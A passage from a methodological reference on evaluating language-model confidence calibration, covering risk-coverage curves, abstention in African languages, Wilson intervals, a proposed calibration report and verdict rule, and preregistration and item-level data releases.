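Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", because a reply can also hedge or leave out a doubtful detail. In one example from the marking instructions for AA-Omniscience, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the instructions, this reply counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. A containment rule, like the one Kim and Kang used, would mark it as right because it contains his name.

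Other researchers remove hedges from the data. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged instead of choosing. These were too few to affect the overall result, since eleven models answering about 7,500 questions produce more than 80,000 answers. Keeping only the questions that all eleven models answered in a usable form had a much larger effect:

| Question set | Original questions | Questions kept | Share dropped |
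|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 230 | 86 | 63% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 2,503 | 23% |
| SAT-EN | 206 | 173 | 16% |
| HaluEval | 2,000 | 1,790 | 11% |
| LifeEval | 808 | 751 | 7% |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 995 | 0.5% |

If any one of the eleven models fails to answer a question, the question is dropped for all of them. Every model is then scored on the same questions, so this is a reasonable way to compare them. But if models fail more often on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier, and the models look less overconfident than they would on the full set.

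The study's largest gap, 25 points of overconfidence on LSAT-AR, also depends most on the rule for dropping questions. Average accuracy on the 86 remaining puzzles was 59%. If average confidence was the same on the 144 dropped puzzles, the gap for the full set would be about 37 points if accuracy on the dropped puzzles was 40%, and about 12 points if it was 80%.

How unusable replies are scored can also change which prompt looks better. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026), a study of African languages, compared a prompt that asked only for an answer with one that also asked for a stated confidence. Models failed to follow the required format more often with the second prompt. When those failures were counted as wrong, the second prompt produced less accurate answers in the African languages, but it produced slightly more accurate ones on questions where both replies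 were usable.

### Risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the results for every possible threshold. The researcher ranks the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and plots the error rate (the risk) among the answers kept. If confidence is informative, the error rate is low at first and rises as the system answers more questions.

In the two-group example, the answers given at 60% confidence are tied, so the values between 50% and 100% coverage assume that the system picks among them at random:

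| Coverage | Error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 75% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 100% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

With a perfect ranking, every right answer would come before every wrong one, and the first error would appear at 82.5% coverage. The area between the real curve and this ideal one measures how much the system loses through poor ranking.

Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show overconfidence or underconfidence. But a company can use the curve to work out how many questions it can safely leave to the system, which it can't do from calibration alone.

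*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares ways of deciding which answers from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, could go out without human review. Nearly all the answers were to questions about a given passage, and about 81% were right. The model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 7 points, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones and took just 8 different values over more than 10,000 answers. Accepting every answer with a stated confidence of at least 50% let almost all of them through, and 82% of those accepted were right.

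The best method was a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. Its ECE was much worse, at 22 points, but the answers it rated above 50% were right 95% of the time and included 76% of all the right answers, which works out to a coverage of about 65%. About 55% of the answers it rated below 50% were also right, so it was underconfident about them. A company choosing the method with the lowest ECE would have rejected the best one for deciding what to decline.

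### Abstention in African languages

Grimbly used risk-coverage curves to measure how much unreliable confidence disadvantages speakers of less-resourced languages. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The seven models in the main comparison, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were right about half as often in the African languages as in English. Their token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 in English.

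Grimbly then measured the share of questions a model could answer in each African language, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its error rate when answering every question in English. The average was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100% and poor ranking for the rest. Even 7.6% is somewhat optimistic, because Grimbly chose and tested each confidence threshold on the same answers.

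Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, reduced the average ECE in the African languages from 43 points to about 5. Coverage stayed at about 7.5%, because Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the confidences. The models would still have to decline more than nine in ten questions to be as reliable as they are in English, but a reader who saw only the ECE would think the correction had solved the problem.

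Comparisons of calibration between the languages also depend on which English questions the researcher includes. The ECE in the African languages was 19 points higher than on all the English questions. It was 9 points lower than on only the hardest English questions, chosen to match the accuracy in the African languages, because the models answered many of those English questions confidently and wrongly.

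## Reporting calibration so that the verdict holds up

When a researcher publishes only one calibration figure, readers can't tell whether a different measure, marking rule or set of questions would have reversed the verdict. A short report can prevent most of these problems, usually without new experiments. The report and decision rule below are this reference's proposals, not an established standard.

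| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact confidence question, and whether the number refers to an event or an answer | Scoring 90% confidence in "no" as a 90% chance of "yes", as in KalshiBench |
| Mean confidence, accuracy and signed gap | Taking a calibration error without a sign for overconfidence |
| A reliability table with the number of answers at each level | Missing opposite errors that cancel in the average |
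| Calibration slope and intercept | Missing confidences that are too extreme but right on average |
| Brier score and log loss, with the clipping rule | Favoring a system that gives every answer the same confidence, or letting a hidden cap decide the log loss |
| Error rate among the most confident answers, next to the rate their confidence implies | Overlooking errors that are small in percentage points but large in odds |
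| Coverage, with results both with and without the declined questions | Mistaking a change in which questions the system answers for a change in calibration |
| Results by difficulty | Mistaking a hard or easy test for a trait of the system |
| An interval for each figure | Mistaking chance for miscalibration |

Researchers should quote the confidence question word for word. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for "a probability that your answer is correct", which leaves little doubt about what the number means. For token confidence, researchers should print the whole prompt that came before the answer.

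Coverage should account for replies that a program couldn't read, as well as refusals. Kim and Kang dropped any reply without a readable answer and confidence. In their worst case, this removed 10% of the replies; the answers were long, and the model often reached the length limit before writing a probability. If a system declines questions but gives its withheld answers when asked, the researcher can report results for all questions as well as for those it initially answered.

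The list leaves out the expected calibration error (ECE) because the reliability table shows the same gaps with their signs. An ECE comparison can also change with the choice of estimator. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 1.7 points on the ordinary ECE but by 5.6 points on the smoothed version (5.9 against 11.5). A researcher who includes an ECE should name the estimator.

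The Brier score and log loss are for comparing systems. They don't decide whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, because neither measures calibration alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes this about the Brier score.

### Intervals

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. When researchers give an interval, they usually add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for small groups of answers that are nearly all correct, which are common at high confidence.

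Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual interval has no width at all when every answer is right. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true share $q$ that satisfies

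$$|\hat p - q| \le 1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$$

If a system makes no errors in 100 answers at 99% confidence, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. That range includes the 1% error rate that 99% confidence implies, so the perfect record is no evidence that 99% was too low.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to questions about the same passage, or from repeated runs of the same question, tend to be right or wrong together. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play strategic games, accounted for this by resampling whole groups of related trials. This widened its intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. If the answers in the two-group example were as closely related as those trials, the margin of error on its 3-point gap would grow from about 2 points to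 9, too large to tell whether the gap is positive or negative.

Intervals also don't account for marking errors. If a language model marks the answers, Arawjo recommends having people mark a random sample and using it to correct the model's marks. Suppose an automatic judge marked 825 of the example's 1,000 answers as right, and people who rechecked a random 100 of the 1,000 accepted three more of those than the judge had. In the simplest version of the correction, accuracy rises from 82.5% to 85.5% and the signed gap goes from −3 to −6 points. The interval also has to widen, because the correction is based on only 100 answers.

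This step is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by many of the usual measures. Using right-or-wrong marks instead didn't remove the risk.

### A rule for the verdict

The proposed rule is to call a system overconfident or underconfident without qualification only if three figures agree and the 95% interval of each excludes the value that means zero error:

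| Figure | Zero error | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| Error rate among the most confident answers | 100% minus their mean confidence | Higher | Lower |

Otherwise, the researcher should name the range of confidence in which each error occurs. This rule applies to answer confidence, so a researcher with event probabilities should first convert them to answer confidence. The signed gap for event probabilities measures a lean towards "yes" or "no".

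Requiring three figures to agree doesn't increase the risk of a false verdict. A calibrated system has about a 5% chance of failing any one of these tests, so it can't fail all three more often than that. Separate verdicts on ten ranges carry more risk, because a calibrated system has about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero error. The researcher should therefore choose the ranges in advance and use wider intervals, such as 99.5% for ten ranges.

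The rule is strict enough that some plainly overconfident systems won't get an unqualified verdict. If every confidence were too high by the same amount in log-odds, the slope would be exactly 1 and the three figures wouldn't agree. The researcher would then report overconfidence at every level, which is almost as informative as an unqualified verdict.

Underconfidence is also harder to establish than overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale. If a model gives answers at 99% confidence, it needs at least 381 answers without a mistake before the upper end of the Wilson interval for its error rate falls below 1%. If its confidence averages 90%, 35 answers without a mistake are enough to put the upper end below 10%. A researcher who wants to detect underconfidence on a small test should therefore use a lower threshold for "most confident".

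### The report for the two-group example

Suppose the system in the two-group example had to state how likely its answer was to be right, from 0% to 100%, so that its numbers are answer confidences. To get results by difficulty, suppose also that noise produced the pattern, as described earlier, with 423 hard questions that had a 60% chance of a right answer and 577 easy ones that had a 99% chance.

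| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 79.5% | 78.3% to 80.7% |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 80.0% to 84.7% |
| Signed gap | −3.0 points | −5.3 to −0.7 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Intercept | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| Log loss (no clipping) | 0.436 | 0.390 to 0.482 |
| Error rate above 90% confidence (1% implied) | 5.0% | 3.4% to 7.3% |
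| Coverage | 100%, nothing declined | |
| Signed gap, hard questions | +4.7 points | −0.2 to +9.5 |
| Signed gap, easy questions | −8.6 points | −10.2 to −7.0 |

The reliability table has two rows:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Signed gap | 95% interval of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 350 | 70% | −10 points | −13.9 to −5.8 |
| 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% | +4 points | +2.4 to +6.3 |

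(The intervals for accuracy, the error rate and the gaps in the reliability table are Wilson intervals. The others use standard errors.)

All three figures in the rule differ from perfect calibration by more than chance would explain, but the signed gap indicates underconfidence, while the slope and the high-confidence error rate indicate overconfidence. Under the rule, the researcher therefore can't give an unqualified verdict. If the 60% answers had been right only half the time, the gap would have been +7 points, the slope 0.70 and the error rate still 5%, so the researcher could have called the system overconfident.

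The results by difficulty are also inconclusive, because the interval for the hard questions includes zero. In the reliability table, the intervals for both rows exclude zero, even when widened to account for testing two ranges. The system is therefore underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 99%. It gave no answers with confidence between those levels, so the data don't support any claim about, say, 80%.

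### Kim and Kang's checklist

Kim and Kang propose a checklist for studies that compare stated with token confidence. It has nine items:

1. The prompt and settings that produced the answer.
2. Confirmation that the token confidence and the mark refer to the model's own answer.
3. The full text before the answer when the researcher calculates token confidence.
4. How the researcher combines the token probabilities.
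5. The marking rule and the answer format.
6. A ranking measure, such as the AUROC, next to the ECE.
7. The ECE estimator and its bins.
8. Intervals for the difference between the two kinds of confidence.
9. If the model rates an answer that someone else supplied, the source and exact wording of that answer.

Ignoring the second item has a large effect. When Kim and Kang calculated token confidence for the answer key's version of the answer instead of the model's own, it fell by an average of 46 points after the original prompt but only 5 after the bare question.

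Their results also support the third item, printing the whole prompt. They compared two prompts that didn't ask for confidence, one with only the question and one that also asked for a short guess. In 4 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, switching between these prompts reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE, by more than chance would explain. Describing a prompt only as "without a confidence request" therefore leaves out wording that can change the result.

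The eighth item comes with a rule much like the one proposed here, that a researcher should call one kind of confidence better only where the intervals exclude zero. A study of token confidence needs both the checklist, which mostly covers how the confidence numbers and marks are produced, and the proposed report, which mostly covers what to calculate from them. The checklist doesn't ask for the signed gap, coverage or results by difficulty. The proposed report doesn't include the AUROC, which can't show overconfidence or underconfidence, but a researcher should add it if anyone will use the confidences to decide which answers to accept.

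### CoherenceBench

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that even a complete calibration report is not enough, because a model can be calibrated on a test while its confidences contradict each other. Their set of measures, CoherenceBench, therefore includes calibration and the AUROC, but also checks whether confidences follow the rules of probability and whether they stay the same when the question or answer is reworded.

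One check uses two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" Once the model learns who the director is, the remaining question can't be harder than the original, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, confidence measured as agreement among 16 replies was lower on the remaining question 31% of the time.

Some of these violations could be due to chance. With 16 replies, 80% agreement has a standard error of 10 points, so two questions of equal difficulty would often appear in the wrong order. Stated confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but this was mostly because the model reported nearly 100% for both questions.

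The researchers also ran a check that is more informative about overconfidence. They tested whether a model's confidences in different answers to the same question add up to 100%, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did with multiple-choice options. When they asked the model about each of its own answers separately, the total differed from 100% by more than 500 percentage points on average. Confidences that add up to far more than 100% are too high whichever answer is right, so this check can reveal overconfidence without an answer key.

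Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are separate properties, because common ways of reducing calibration error left the contradictions unchanged. But in one of their own results, asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced both its calibration error, by 22%, and its inconsistency on two-step questions, by 41%.

They also argue that a model can be well calibrated on a whole test but not on parts of it. Their example is the subset of questions that the model gets wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. That subset is an unfair test because nobody can identify it before the answers are marked. The argument is stronger for subsets defined by topic or difficulty, which is a reason to report calibration separately for each.

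Coherence checks are a useful addition when the researcher can ask the system further questions. They can't replace comparing its confidence with outcomes, because a system can be perfectly coherent and still wrong about how often it is right. They also often don't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident. If a model is more confident in the harder of two questions, it could be overconfident on the harder one or underconfident on the easier one.

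### Leaderboards and single numbers

People who rank models may object that a leaderboard needs one number. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts this and proposes the same kind of score as Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty for wrong answers but not for declined questions. Ravikumar would publish the ranking at several penalties, and the results for eight older models on the factual test SimpleQA show why:

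| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |

A system that declined every question would score 0 and beat all eight models at both penalties for wrong answers. A leaderboard can still rank models at one penalty, as long as it states which. That ranking shows which model is most useful at that penalty, but a low score alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a model can lose points by knowing little or by guessing too readily.

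The share of questions left unattempted ranged from 0.9% to 75.3% among these models, and Ravikumar warns that calibration figures aren't comparable unless this share is reported. Ravikumar would therefore also publish how often each model declines and a proper score for the answers it gives.

A leaderboard with room for only one more column could replace its unsigned ECE with two columns, for the overconfident and underconfident parts that Berta and colleagues estimate separately. Readers would then see 2 points of overconfidence and 5 points of underconfidence in the two-group example.

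### Letting the use decide

Another objection is that a general report is unnecessary because the right measure depends on how the confidence will be used. This is correct for someone who knows the use. Kim and Kang argue that no prompt gives a neutral measure of token confidence. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to show it to the user, they recommend calculating token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer. If the model checks answers from another source, the developer should calibrate it on answers from that source.

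Researchers who publish a calibration result usually don't know all the ways it will be used. If they include counts in the reliability table, readers can calculate what the result means for their own use. Suppose a user gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 3 for each wrong one. In the two-group example, accepting only the 99% answers earns 475 − 75 = 400 points, while accepting all the answers earns 825 − 525 = 300. This user does better by ignoring the 60% answers, even though the system is underconfident about them. Readers could not have calculated this from the signed gap of −3 percentage points alone.

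### Selective reporting and preregistration

A long list of measures also gives researchers more results to choose from. Selective reporting is especially easy in experiments with AI systems because running another version takes so little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on the combination chosen.

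A fixed list of figures makes omissions visible, and the decision rule specifies in advance which three count. But researchers can still adjust the prompt, the marking rule or the confidence threshold until those three agree. *Preregistration* limits this by requiring researchers to publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. For a calibration study, the plan should include the model version, the exact confidence question, the marking and clipping rules, the ranges of confidence, the measure of difficulty and the treatment of refusals. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

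Several studies show that this is practical. The eleven-model study by Michael and colleagues had a registered plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed the prompts, the pass criteria and the scripts for judging replies, and its program stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the one in the plan. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), on what language models say about themselves, specified the expected direction and size of each result before the final test. Nine of the thirteen results matched exactly, and because the plan was public, readers can see that the other four did not.

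Critics reply that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, since a researcher can run experiments first and register only what worked. Vaccaro answers that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary. Disclosing earlier attempts helps, though a dishonest researcher can still hide them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. The researcher registers the analysis and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. The authors tested this on two tasks known to have no real effect, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect in one model, it failed to do so in the next model 73.9% of the time on one task and 72.7% on the other.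 In their own preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

This protocol suits claims about AI systems in general better than claims about one model. Calibration can change between models, so a result that disappears in the next model may still be true of the first. To test one model, a researcher can register the plan before using new questions. Forecasting makes this easy, because the researcher can register the plan and collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

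### Releasing the answers

To find mistakes in the analysis, readers need the models' individual answers, which preregistration doesn't provide. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish these answers alongside every benchmark score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark questions, all in one format.

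A calibration study should release the prompt, the full reply, the confidence, the mark and whether the system declined for each question. KalshiBench's published tables revealed its mistake but allowed only approximate Brier scores. With the individual answers, anyone could have calculated the scores exactly. Readers could also recheck the few confident errors that can decide a verdict.

Keeping full replies is important because programs sometimes misread them. In Kim and Kang's study, 331 of 19,604 replies had no recognizable label for the probability, so the program took the first number between 0 and 1. Because the researchers still had the replies, they could confirm that leaving out these 331 didn't change the main result. Replies from commercial models may be impossible to reproduce because, as Vaccaro notes, a model's behavior can change even when its version name stays the same.

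If researchers publish their questions, developers may train future models on them, which would make the test easier for those models. Researchers who want to keep the questions secret can still release a table with the confidence, mark, difficulty and coverage status for each question. Readers could recalculate every figure in the proposed report from this table, but they would have to trust the marking.
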